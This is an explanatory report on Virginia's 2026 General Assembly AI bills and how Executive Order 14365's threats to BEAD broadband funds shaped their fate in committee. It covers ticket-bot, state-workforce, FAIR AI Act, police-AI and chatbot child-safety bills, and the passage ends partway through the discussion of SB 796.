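# Virginia's 2026 artificial intelligence bills and Trump's executive order on state AI laws

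## The executive order, the broadband programme and Virginia's 2026 session

Between January and March 2026, Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, considered bills on artificial intelligence in chatbots, health insurance, therapy, political advertising, schools and police work. Most did not become law that year. On December 11, 2025, five weeks before the session opened, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to deny certain broadband money to states whose AI laws they judged "onerous".

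WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Virginia Public Radio report of February 20, described how the president's order was holding back legislators who wanted limits on AI. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House of Delegates' Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation (the House technology committee), was taking the order's warning seriously. Senator Bill Stanley, a Republican, was not, and told the reporter, "We make our own decisions for our children." Three months later, Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) concluded that the administration's threats had "played a part" in killing the bills.

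### What the order directs

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, not a statute. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, wrote that Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, drew the same distinction for Vermont's legislature in January. An AI law that Virginia enacted in 2026 would therefore have bound companies unless a court or Congress intervened.

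The executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), assigns tasks to officials, most of them with deadlines. Section 2 makes it federal policy to have a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, and that phrase is the standard for judging state laws in the later sections.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on some other ground. Bullock thought the commerce argument was weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive this kind of challenge unless they purposely favour in-state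 businesses over outsiders, which the best-known state AI laws do not do. He also expected "slim pickings" for the preemption argument, because there was little federal AI regulation for a state law to conflict with.

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identified the onerous ones. The order does not define "onerous" beyond conflict with the policy in section 2. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The second category was awkward for Virginia, where several of the bills required someone to disclose a use of AI. State legislators had little else to indicate which laws would be listed. Trump named one state law he objected to, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic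 discrimination". A draft leaked in November had also attacked California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols. The final text dropped that reference, and Bullock lowered his estimate that such laws would become targets from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

Section 5(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a notice setting conditions on the money left in a broadband programme called BEAD. States with laws on the section 4 list were to be ineligible for "non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Section 5(b) is wider and vaguer, and has no deadline. All federal agencies are to review their discretionary grants and determine whether they may require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. By Bullock's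 figures, the federal government distributes about a trillion dollars a year to state and local governments, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants.

Two further sections direct the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its rules on deception override state law. Section 8 instructs two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. Only this section could lead to the general displacement of state law that the order's title suggests. Bullock nonetheless identified section 5 as the part with the most potential to affect state legislation. A state worried about losing its grants may drop a bill before any court reviews it.

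### Which laws the exemptions protect

Section 8(b) lists subjects that the proposal to Congress must leave to the states: child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Some of Virginia's bills, especially those on children and chatbots, clearly fell within these subjects.

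The exemptions limit only the proposal to Congress. Sections 3, 4 and 5 have no similar exemptions. As the order is written, the Commerce Department could list a child-safety law or a law on how state agencies use AI as onerous, the task force could sue over it, and the state could lose broadband money because of it.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, did not expect federal officials to challenge state child-safety laws. She accepted that section 8(b) "nominally" modifies only the legislative proposal, but predicted that officials would treat it as guidance for the whole order. She argued that suing states over laws that protect children would look terrible, and that the officials carrying out the order had too few staff to pursue every state AI law, so they would need some way of choosing. She even called the exemption a green light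 for state laws on chatbots and children. Bullock was less confident, because "child safety" is a loose category and legislators could recast many of the laws the White House most disliked as child-safety laws. The administration might not want to leave all of them alone.

While Virginia's session was still running, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing a Republican state representative in Utah, Doug Fiefia, to abandon a bill that would have made frontier AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs dated February 12, called the bill "unfixable" and said the office was "categorically opposed" to it. The memo gives no reason except that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda, so it does not prove that the child-protection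 part caused the objection; the transparency rules may have been enough. Still, the White House opposed the bill despite its child-safety purpose and its Republican sponsor in a Republican state.

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer who carried many of Virginia's AI bills, drew that lesson. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports that she first thought her bill on children and chatbots was probably safe, because the order left child safety, among other topics, to the states. The following week she was citing Utah. She had read more into section 8(b) than it contains, though Pfefferkorn, who had read the text closely, had also counted on it.

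### The broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in the infrastructure act of 2021 to extend high-speed internet service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme. Its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) puts the programme's size at $42.45 billion. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) describes how states receive the money. A formula sets each state's allocation by its share of the locations that lack broadband, adjusted for places where building is expensive. The state then submits an initial and a final proposal for spending the money, and NTIA checks that the proposed use is in the public interest and fits the purposes Congress listed. The main purpose is building networks, and others include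 mapping, connections for community institutions and apartment buildings, and affordable devices. If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must redistribute the remainder among the other states by the same formula.

Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) defines non-deployment funds as the money left over once a state's internet connections are made. That remainder became very large in June 2025, when NTIA introduced its "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. These dropped a preference for fibre-optic cable and various labour and climate requirements, opened the competition to fixed wireless and satellite companies, and made the states choose their providers again. Broadband Communities' *BEAD restructuring notice rescinds final proposal approvals* (2025) reported that NTIA also withdrew its approval of every non-deployment activity in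 the states' initial proposals. McGrail puts the resulting pool at more than $21 billion, about half the programme.

Virginia's final allocation was close to $1.5 billion, according to VPM News, and the Commerce Department had approved the state's final proposal in November 2025. Section 5(a) threatened only the money left after paying for approved connections. Hayes put that remainder at $300 million on one occasion and at more than $800 million on another.

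This was the second attempt within a year to tie BEAD to state AI policy. In June 2025, supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws tried to add one to a budget bill. Under the last drafts, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding would have put their BEAD money at risk, and the Senate removed the measure. In WMRA's *Virginia delegates reflects on potential federal moratorium on state level AI regulation* (2025), Maldonado hoped that, without a moratorium, transparency in the private sector would build public trust in the industry. The executive order gave states no choice about whether to put their BEAD money at risk, and Congress did not vote on it, as it would have on the moratorium.

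The missing vote is the main legal weakness of section 5(a). As McGrail reconstructs it, the administration's implicit theory is that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI reduce the value of the networks BEAD pays for. He answers that the statute never mentions AI and that its "public interest" test applies to a state's spending plan, not to its laws in general. If NTIA could refuse a state its share over an unrelated policy, the formula Congress wrote would have little effect, and the agency could as easily punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules. Bullock called the supposed link between AI laws and broadband "a hard argument to take seriously". He pointed to a close precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation could not make its grants conditional on cooperation with immigration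 enforcement.

States would still have had trouble winning. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, and told the reviewing court to uphold them unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state could reply that this rule doesn't cover decisions beyond NTIA's powers, but McGrail notes that the Supreme Court has recently construed this sort of argument narrowly. The two lawyers also disagree about whether the threat is severe enough to be unconstitutional coercion. Bullock thought the claim at least plausible, but McGrail did not, because even the most exposed states stood to lose only 2 or 3 percent of a year's spending, compared with more than 10 percent in the Medicaid case where the Supreme Court found coercion.

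The odds of winning in court were perhaps less important to a legislature than the risk to its funding. Bullock observed that the prospect of having the money denied or delayed, "perhaps for years", might be enough to discourage even a state that would eventually have won.

### How a Virginia bill moves, and when

In Virginia, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its patron. The bill goes to a committee, which can report it to the full chamber unchanged, with amendments, or with a substitute that replaces the whole text. If the chamber passes the bill, it goes to a committee in the other chamber. Van Ee (2026), in *2026 Legislative Report No. 2*, a memo for Fairfax County's supervisors, describes crossover as the last day for a chamber to act on its own bills, except budget bills. After that, each chamber can consider only bills the other has passed. If the two chambers pass different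 versions of a bill, a conference committee of members from both tries to reconcile them.

The governor may then sign the bill, return it with amendments, veto it, or let it become law without her signature, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *How a Bill Becomes a Law in Virginia*. Legislators return about six weeks after adjournment for a reconvened session to consider her vetoes and amendments. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. New laws normally take effect on July 1.

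Committees have several ways to stop a bill, and the Virginia Legislative Information System's *Glossary of Legislative Terms* distinguishes them:

- A committee that continues a bill, or carries it over, holds it for the next year's regular session. It can do this only in an even-numbered year, and the bill keeps its number.
- A committee that lays a bill on the table removes it from consideration, which normally ends it for the session.
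- A committee strikes a bill when it takes it off the docket, often because the patron has asked. Hayes did this with a bill of his own, on bots that buy up concert tickets.
- A committee can also take no action, in which case the bill dies at the deadline.

None of this requires a vote of the full chamber. A bill "continued to 2027" has been neither passed nor defeated, although the 2026 calendar set November 16 as the last day to act on it. It was common for bills to fail in the 2026 session. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026) counts 2,366 bills introduced and 1,156 that passed both chambers, a little under half.

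The official session calendar from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) shows how badly the federal deadlines fitted the state's own.

| Date in 2026 | Executive order | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | AI Litigation Task Force due | |
| January 14 | | Session convenes |
| February 17 | | Crossover |
| March 9 | | Last day for committee action |
| March 11 | List of onerous laws and BEAD notice due | |
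| March 14 | | Adjournment |
| April 13 | | Governor's deadline to act on bills |
| April 22 | | Reconvened session |
| July 1 | | New laws normally take effect |

The 90 days from the signing of the order ended on March 11, two days after the last possible committee vote and three days before adjournment. Committee members therefore had to decide before they could know which laws the Commerce Department would name. They would have had to wait much longer for the funding rules. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), published on June 30, reported that NTIA's head was promising new guidance for "this summer".

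Even if it had been published on time, the first list could have omitted all of Virginia's 2026 legislation. Read literally, section 4 calls for an evaluation of *existing* laws, and a bill passed in March would not normally take effect until July. But the order neither mentions nor rules out a second list, and section 5(b) refers to laws that states might enact later, so a cautious legislator could not assume that a new law would escape the order's effects.

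Still, the committees had a choice. The governor had until April 13 to act, a month past the federal deadline, and the reconvened session was later still. Legislators could have passed a bill in March and relied on her to amend or veto it once the list was out. That would have meant trusting the Commerce Department to be on time and leaving the whole risk to a governor in her first months in office. Her spokesperson told VPM News that her staff were already working with patrons to account for federal actions that put broadband funding at risk.

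### From the 2025 veto to the 2026 session

Virginia had come close to enacting a broad AI law a year earlier. Maldonado's House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, covered AI systems used for consequential decisions about people. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) gives employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance as examples. The bill would have required companies to adopt safeguards against algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of AI in ways that unlawfully disfavour people in protected groups. It passed the Senate by 21 to 19 and the House by 52 to 46, according to the vote history kept by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP).

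Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He argued in *Governor's Veto* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025) that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers, and that a rigid framework would most burden small firms without legal departments. He used the word "onerous" twice, almost nine months before Trump's order. The House sustained the veto on April 2. If Youngkin had signed the bill, Virginia would have entered 2026 with a law on the same subject as the Colorado act that Trump singled out.

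A week after the order, Maldonado told the news site Dogwood that she would not reintroduce the bill and preferred targeted measures on which legislators could find common ground (*Trump tries to block AI regulations as Virginia lawmakers eye reforms*, 2025). She said she was seeking consensus and did not attribute her decision to the order. Virginia's existing AI laws were already narrow, covering criminal proceedings, health care facilities and police questioning of children. In the same article, Max Shapiro, a former legislative aide, argued instead for a few well-chosen changes to the state code that would carry over to everything else. The 2026 bills followed Maldonado's approach, so each could succeed or fail on its own.

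The veto threat had meanwhile receded. Democrats won the governorship and enlarged their House majority in November 2025. Ballotpedia's *2026 Virginia legislative session* (2026) lists Abigail Spanberger as governor and gives Democrats 64 of 100 seats in the House and 21 of 40 in the Senate. Neither majority reached the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Democrats were less likely to need an override with a governor of their own party.

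Even under Democratic control, some legislators were cautious about regulating AI. In September 2025, three months before the order, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the General Assembly's permanent research body on technology, met to consider AI proposals for the coming session. Radio IQ's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws* (2025) reports that Hayes, who also led this meeting, called for a "measured" approach so that new rules would not do as much harm as good. Delegate Mike Cherry said he would rather the federal government took the lead, but conceded that it tends to be slower than the states. Hayes saw no need to get too far ahead, noting that even California had to amend its data privacy law after passing it.

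## How the House technology committee screened AI bills

In interviews and at a committee hearing in February 2026, Hayes said an AI bill had to meet three tests: it could not conflict with the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, cost the state money that the budget did not provide, or put the BEAD money at risk. Only the BEAD test came from the executive order. A legislature might apply the other two in any year, so an AI bill's failure in 2026 does not by itself show that the federal threat stopped it.

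### The tests and the people who applied them

The Consumer Data Protection Act, passed in 2021, lets Virginians see, correct and delete the personal data that companies hold about them, and refuse some uses of it. An AI bill could conflict with the act, for example, by setting different consent rules for the same use of data. The act does not cover state and local government bodies, so bills about state employees or the police should have passed this test easily. Neither VPM News nor Cardinal News (2026) reports a bill that failed only because it conflicted with the act.

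The two outlets differ slightly on the other tests. According to VPM News, a bill could not significantly affect the state budget, while Cardinal News reports that a bill could cost money if the budget paid for it. VPM News also reports that a bill could not conflict with Trump's order, while Cardinal News reports that it could not endanger the BEAD money. In principle, a bill could contradict the order's policy without costing Virginia any money if the Commerce Department never listed it. In February, however, legislators could only guess what the list would include.

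Hayes told Radio IQ that assessing the risk of each bill was a group effort that included Governor Spanberger's office. VPM News reported that the attorney general's office, state agencies and other, unnamed stakeholders also took part, and that Hayes said the vetting began before Spanberger took office. Spanberger's spokesperson said the governor's staff wanted AI bills to respond to "the needs of Virginia workers", to help make Virginia "the top state in the nation for business", and to take account of federal threats to the broadband money. The spokesperson did not rank these aims, which could easily conflict.

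This group left little public record. A bill's official history shows its referrals and votes but not whether anyone flagged it, and a committee does not have to give reasons for setting a bill aside. For most bills, the reason has to be inferred from the text, the state's cost estimate and what the patron later told reporters.

### How much broadband money was at risk

Hayes gave three different figures for the money at stake. In the Radio IQ interview, which WHRO published on February 20, he said Virginia still had $300 million "out there on the hook". At a committee hearing three days later, he spoke of "over $800 million". On May 26, he told Radio IQ that $1.48 billion was at stake.

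Federal figures explain two of the three. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Virginia Overview* (2026), which uses data from November 2025, gives these amounts:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Virginia's total BEAD allocation | $1,481,489,573 |
| Cost of internet connections in the final proposal | $545,170,411 |
| Remainder | $936,319,162 |

The Office of the Governor of Virginia likewise reported in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Federal Approval of Virginia’s BEAD Final Proposal* (2025) that NTIA had authorised "over $545 million" in awards to 23 internet providers. The cost had barely changed by August 2026, when Neenan (2026) put it at more than $545 million in *Virginia Moves Forward on BEAD Contracts*.

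Section 5(a) of the order covers only non-deployment funds, so Virginia could have lost at most about $936 million, a little under two thirds of its allocation. The $1.48 billion that Hayes mentioned in May is the whole allocation, including the money already approved for connections.

His "over $800 million" looks like an older estimate of the remainder. *Virginia Broadband Update July 2025*, a slide presentation by the state's Department of Housing and Community Development (DHCD), which runs the broadband programme, used the same phrase. In its November 2025 report on the federal approval, Cardinal News said the state's rewritten plan would cost $613 million, which would have left about $868 million. The approved awards totalled less than $613 million, so the remainder grew.

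The $300 million is harder to explain, and it matches neither the federal nor the state accounts. The closest figure is the roughly $270 million Virginia cut from its own construction costs, from an early estimate of $815 million to the final $545 million, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

DHCD wanted to use the remainder to extend mobile phone coverage to places without any, bring broadband to individual apartments, work with other state agencies on getting people online, and reach homes that the federal maps had missed. NTIA had not agreed to any of this since its June 2025 reforms. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* on September 30, 2026 that states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their money. In its overview, NTIA labels Virginia's entire $936 million "cost savings". When the agency approved the state's plan, its head,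 Arielle Roth, praised Virginia for "nearly a billion dollars in savings".

Virginia might therefore have lost the money even if it had passed no AI bills. Hayes could reasonably answer that this was no reason to give the Commerce Department another excuse to withhold the money.

### Hayes's own ticket bill

One bill the group flagged was Hayes's own. Pope (2025), in *How can Virginia crack down on AI ticket hoarders?*, traced it to a Frankie Beverly and Maze tour. Hayes and his wife both tried to buy floor seats the moment they went on sale but couldn't get any, though other vendors were offering them. The couple later learned that bots had bought the seats. Hayes wanted to limit how many tickets a buyer could get at once. Alan Shark, a professor at George Mason University, doubted this would work because the bots' operators could invent millions of identities and buy a small block of tickets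 under each.

The bill that Hayes introduced in January contained no such limit. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 825* (2026) would have made ticket sellers show the full price, including fees, at every step of a sale. Resellers would have had to tell buyers when they were offering "speculative" tickets, which they did not yet have, and sellers would have owed refunds for counterfeit tickets and cancelled events. Artificial intelligence appears only in the last part of the bill, which would have required the attorney general's consumer protection staff to study the ticket market by December 1, 2026, including the use of AI to buy tickets and other states' attempts to restrict it.

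HB 825 went to the Committee on Labor and Commerce rather than Hayes's own committee. A subcommittee there voted 7 to 0 on February 12 to recommend striking it, according to VPAP's *HB825* (2026). Hayes did not disagree when Radio IQ's reporter suggested he had feared the Trump administration would see the bill as an encroachment. He answered that the "collaborative group" had flagged it and that he had then asked for it to be stricken. VPM News reports more generally that his AI bills could not pass the three tests.

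Cost was probably not the obstacle. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) concluded that HB 825 needed no budget amendment, although the department could not estimate the study's cost. The bill also did not deal with personal data. The executive order is the remaining explanation, but it is hard to see what the Commerce Department could have objected to in the text. Rules on ticket prices place no burden on AI developers, and a study does not bind anyone. Another of Hayes's bills, HB 797, survived the session by becoming a study. If the group flagged HB 825 because of the order, it was apparently reacting more to the bill's subject than to its wording.

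### HB 310: counting the state jobs that AI changes

Delegate Michael Feggans, a Democrat from Virginia Beach, wanted the state to track how AI affected its own workforce. According to WHRO's *Virginia legislators consider tracking how AI affects jobs at state agencies* (2026), he modeled his proposal on a bill in Congress by Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Their bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs. Feggans left private companies out of his bill, which he told the station was "not an anti-technology bill."

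LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) contains the version of HB 310 that the technology committee proposed on February 2. That version would have required each state agency, starting in 2028, to report every year how many positions it had eliminated, left unfilled or materially altered because of AI, how many employees it had retrained, and how many jobs it had created to run the systems. Agencies would also have described the AI system behind each change. Job losses would have counted only if they were "substantially" the result of AI. An agency that reported ten or more effects on jobs in a year would have had 180 days to write a plan for retraining or reassigning the people affected.

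This version was less demanding than the original bill, which required quarterly reports and allowed 120 days for the plan. Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026) records that the technology committee's Communications Subcommittee approved it by 7 votes to 3 on February 2. The full committee sent it to the Appropriations Committee the same day. WHRO described the committee's vote as party-line. Four days later, an Appropriations subcommittee voted 7 to 0 to lay the bill on the table.

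Between the two votes, on February 4, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget published its cost estimate for the new version of HB 310. Changes to the state's personnel software would cost at least $126,720, a small sum for a state government. Universities and some state authorities use other software, and the department could not estimate their costs. The personnel agency offers no retraining, so it would need more staff if the bill required it to provide some, and that cost was open-ended. HB 310 therefore needed a budget amendment, and under Hayes's second test it could not go ahead without one.

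The estimate also listed two drafting problems. For its training partnerships, HB 310 borrowed a definition of "institutions of higher education" that excludes public ones, and the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget was unsure whether Feggans had intended this. The bill also sent displaced workers to the Virginia Employment Commission for career services, although many of those services had moved to a different department. Planning and Budget had raised both problems on January 29, but the technology committee left them in when it rewrote the bill four days later.

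VPM News lists HB 310 among the AI bills that failed and reports that the patrons of those bills mostly blamed Trump's order, but it does not quote Feggans. The order is a weak explanation for HB 310's failure, because the bill imposed no duties on AI companies and section 8(b) would leave states to regulate their own use of AI. Cost is a likelier explanation, especially since the bill failed in a subcommittee that reviews spending.

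### HB 713 and SB 365: the FAIR AI Act

The same Appropriations subcommittee stopped HB 713, the Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act, or FAIR AI Act, from Delegates Josh Thomas and Maldonado. The order was much more likely to cover this bill. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 713* (2026) is barely two pages long and does three largely separate things.

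It would have required the developer of a "base" model, a large AI model that others can adapt for particular tasks, to disclose seven facts in its terms of service:

- the name of the model
- the developer
- the place where the developer is incorporated
- the release date of the latest version
- the date of the last update to the training data
- the languages the model supports
- a link to the terms of service

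The bill also barred a company that had built or modified a harmful AI system from arguing in its defence that the system had acted autonomously. A company that had used such a system could not simply blame it. Defendants could still use existing common-law defences, including that another person's conduct had caused the harm. The bill created a fund, controlled by the attorney general, to help state agencies act against "artificial intelligence system misuse, bias, and workforce disruption". The act was to take effect in July 2027.

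Technology companies opposed the bill. In a comment for the February 9 hearing, the industry association Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's rules on liability, disclosure and enforcement and argued that they did not clearly address any gap in existing law (Virginia House of Delegates, *Public Comments for 02/09/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) made a longer case in a letter to the committee, warning that the disclosures would expose trade secrets, that the limits on defences amounted to strict liability, and that companies would face a growing number of inconsistent state laws.

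The trade-secret objection is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Developers would have had to disclose the date they last updated their training data, but not what the data contained. The claim about strict liability, which means liability without fault, is also overstated. The bill removed one excuse, but plaintiffs would still have had to prove the rest of their case. CCIA's objection to the enforcement fund was stronger. The bill does not define "workforce disruption" or make it unlawful, so it is unclear what the state would have been enforcing. The bill also sets no penalty for developers that ignore the disclosure rule.

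The technology committee sent HB 713 to Appropriations on February 9, and the subcommittee there voted 5 to 0 two days later to table it. CCIA's letter is dated February 13, too late to have affected either vote. The official record includes no reason for the decision. Money may again have been a factor, since the new fund would have been empty until the legislature put money in it.

Oddly, HB 713 got through the technology committee even though its disclosure rule resembled one of the few kinds of law that the order singles out. The members may have thought that requiring disclosure of seven mundane facts was safe, or they may have expected Appropriations to deal with the bill. Hayes's committee did not use the BEAD test to stop HB 713, the bill it most obviously applied to, but only two weeks later it was postponing other bills on that ground.

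The Senate had already acted on its own version, SB 365, which was sponsored by Senator Stella Pekarsky, a Fairfax Democrat, and has the same official summary as HB 713. On February 4, the Senate Committee on General Laws and Technology voted 14 to 0, with one abstention, to continue the bill to 2027, according to VPAP's *SB365* (2026). VPM News reports that concern about the broadband money stopped Pekarsky's "other AI-focused bill", evidently this one. The best evidence that the order hurt the FAIR AI Act therefore comes from a committee that Hayes did not control. The Senate bill was still alive, while HB 713 was finished.

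### HB 1294 and HB 1295: police use of AI

Virginia law already requires a human to make decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, even when software produces a recommendation. Delegate Nadarius Clark, with Maldonado as co-patron, wanted to add rules for the investigations that come before those decisions.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) would have required an officer who used AI in a criminal investigation to disclose it in the official police report. The covered tools included facial recognition and other biometric identification, licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, social media analysis, and "predictive policing" software that singles out individuals. The report would have had to name the tool and explain its role, including whether it had produced a lead or helped to identify a suspect. Prosecutors and the defence would have received the report after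 an arrest, and the police would have had 30 days to disclose any later use of AI.

HB 1294 also covered reports written with the help of AI. It would have required each report to carry a disclaimer and, where technically feasible, to indicate which parts the software had generated. Officers would have had to certify that they had checked these reports for accuracy. The bill would also have required police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and the software to record who had edited the text and what video or audio it had drawn on.

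The companion bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1295* (2026), would have required every police force and sheriff's department to publish an inventory of its AI systems by November 1 each year. The inventory would have listed each system's vendor, capabilities, limitations, types of input and output data, and authorised and unauthorised uses. Residents could have sued to enforce either bill after giving the agency 90 days' notice to correct the problem. They could have won a court order and their legal fees, but no damages.

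On February 2, the Communications Subcommittee recommended continuing both bills to 2027, and the full committee did so the same day. Both panels used voice votes, which leave no record of how each member voted. The House's page shows no cost estimate for either bill, so if members were worried about the expense, they had no official figure. VPM News lists the police disclosure bill among the bills that failed but gives no specific reason.

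Most of the duties in these bills fell on the police, but the order might have applied to HB 1294's requirement for an editing record, which in practice would have fallen on the companies that sell report-writing software. That is a weak basis for a federal challenge, though a cautious committee might not have wanted to risk one.

The subcommittee's other decisions that morning are a reason not to infer too much from the postponement. It continued a bill to create a volunteer cyber corps, which did not regulate AI, and HB 1521, which would have established rights in digital property and technology resources, offered safe harbours and prevented local governments from making their own rules. Much of HB 1521 was in line with what Trump wanted. The subcommittee also approved three bills that morning: HB 310, HB 797 and a bill on AI in schools.

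### The argument over caution

As well as citing the money, Hayes told VPM News that many of the AI bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology", a judgement he based on 30 years in technology management. "We're not in the business of passing ideas," he said. "We're passing law." He thought a state could do better by letting new ideas settle before it adopted them, and he told Radio IQ in May that the delay would let Virginia see which regulations worked elsewhere. He still accepted, in the VPM News interview, that the states had to deal with the harms of AI because the federal government had yet to offer a plan.

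The bills partly support him. HB 310 cited the wrong definition, and HB 713 set up a fund to enforce rules it didn't contain. But poor drafting is a better reason to work on a bill than to wait a year, because legislators can correct such faults with a substitute. The technology committee wrote a substitute for HB 310 that still cited the wrong definition.

Stanley rejected the idea that Washington's displeasure should matter. "We don't have to follow what Washington does all the time," he said in Radio IQ's February report. He had voted for SB 796, a fellow Republican's bill on chatbots and children. In that answer he defended state authority in principle, but did not say what would replace the federal money for a county waiting for mobile coverage.

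Pekarsky took the threat more seriously than Stanley did. She told VPM News that she understood the concern about broadband, but added, "I don't think we can legislate from a position of fear." She was then trying to save her remaining AI bill, on guidance for schools, and argued that students' data needed protection from companies that would profit from it. In Radio IQ's February report, she also said that she did not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI while the states held back. Hayes saw no federal plan either, but he and Pekarsky disagreed about whether Virginia could risk acting before there was one.

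On February 23, Hayes's committee postponed SB 586, a bill on AI in health insurance from Senator Saddam Azlan Salim, another Fairfax Democrat, because of the BEAD money. Salim told VPM News afterwards that the concerns were "real" and blamed the federal government, which he said did not want the states to do anything. By the spring he was blaming his colleagues, telling Cardinal News that legislators were moving too slowly and using the order as a "smoke screen" while various groups studied the issue. He did not believe his bills would have affected the broadband funds, and he argued that the administration was cutting Virginia's funding whatever the state did. He also said the attorney general's office could have sued if the administration had withheld the money over an AI law.

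Salim's point about the cuts is strong because NTIA had counted the whole remainder as savings before the order existed. A lawsuit was a less reliable remedy because Congress had made NTIA's BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge.

"Smoke screen" implies that Hayes and others did not really fear losing the money, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hayes had urged caution in September 2025, before Trump signed the order, so he might well have postponed some of these bills anyway. He also led both the committee that postponed bills and JCOTS, the commission that was supposed to study them. But he gave up his own ticket bill too, months after saying publicly how much he wanted one, which is hard to explain if the fear was only a pretext.

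## Chatbots and children: SB 796 and HB 635

Virginia legislators introduced two bills in 2026 to protect children from harm by chatbots. SB 796, sponsored by Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 1. Maldonado's HB 635 never left Hayes's House technology committee, which postponed it on February 9 and postponed SB 796 on March 2. JCOTS then studied both bills. Child safety was the subject on which legislators had most reason to hope that the executive order would not affect their bills.

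### How SB 796 lost its age check

*Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), as Durant introduced it on January 23, would have barred anyone under 18 from using "companion chatbots", which companies design or market as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. Operators would have had to check each user's age before granting access, using a driving licence, a bank account or something equally reliable, and delete the data within 24 hours. If a minor got in because an operator had broken this rule, the operator would have been strictly liable for any death, suicide attempt or other serious harm that followed, so a family would not have had to prove carelessness.

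The bill also covered general chatbots with at least a million monthly users, if minors in Virginia were likely to use them. It would have required operators to watch for emotional dependence and suicidal thoughts, and barred them from building features that helped children hide their use from their parents. A separate rule would have barred chatbots from producing "explicit content" for anyone who had not passed an age check. The term covered obscene sexual material, graphic violence, and content that promoted suicide or explained how to commit it.

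By February 11, the Senate Committee on General Laws and Technology had a substitute that replaced the ban with a system of restricted features. In this version from the Virginia General Assembly, anyone could use a chatbot without an account in a "limited-access mode". Five features stayed locked until the user created an account and proved their age:

- personalisation based on a profile or earlier sessions
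- messages that the chatbot or its operator sends first
- long sessions that risk causing dependence or harm
- simulated relationships
- explicit content

Adults could then use all five. Minors needed the consent of a parent who had also passed an age check, and even with that consent they could not get explicit content. If a chatbot showed a child a crisis message, the operator had to notify the parent immediately, provided it had a way to reach them.

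The substitute would have affected many more people than Durant's original. A 40-year-old who wanted ChatGPT to remember earlier conversations would have had to prove his age. Companies would have had until September 1, two months after most new Virginia laws take effect, to lock the restricted features on every account without a verified age.

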